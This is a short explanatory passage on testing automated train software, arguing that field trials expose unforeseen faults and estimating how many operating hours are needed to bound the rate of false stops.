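Field trials are better at exposing faults than at proving that there are none. If the software misses one clearly visible person, that is enough to show a problem. Running on real track can also reveal problems nobody thought to simulate, such as poor satellite reception or a map that no longer matches the line. *A testing strategy to limit field tests* (Spenneberg, Bauer and colleagues) proposes moving much of AutomatedTrain's testing off the track because field tests are complex, expensive and slow. That is reasonable for repeated checks of known situations,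 as long as enough field testing remains to find unknown ones.

Trials can also run long enough to measure the rate of false stops. A hundred hours without a false stop support an upper bound of one per 33 hours. A bound of one per 1,000 hours requires about 3,000 hours without a false stop, or 400 days for one train running seven and a half hours a day. Ten trains in shadow mode could collect that in 40 days, but a full year would be better, because 40 days in summer include no snow and few fallen leaves.
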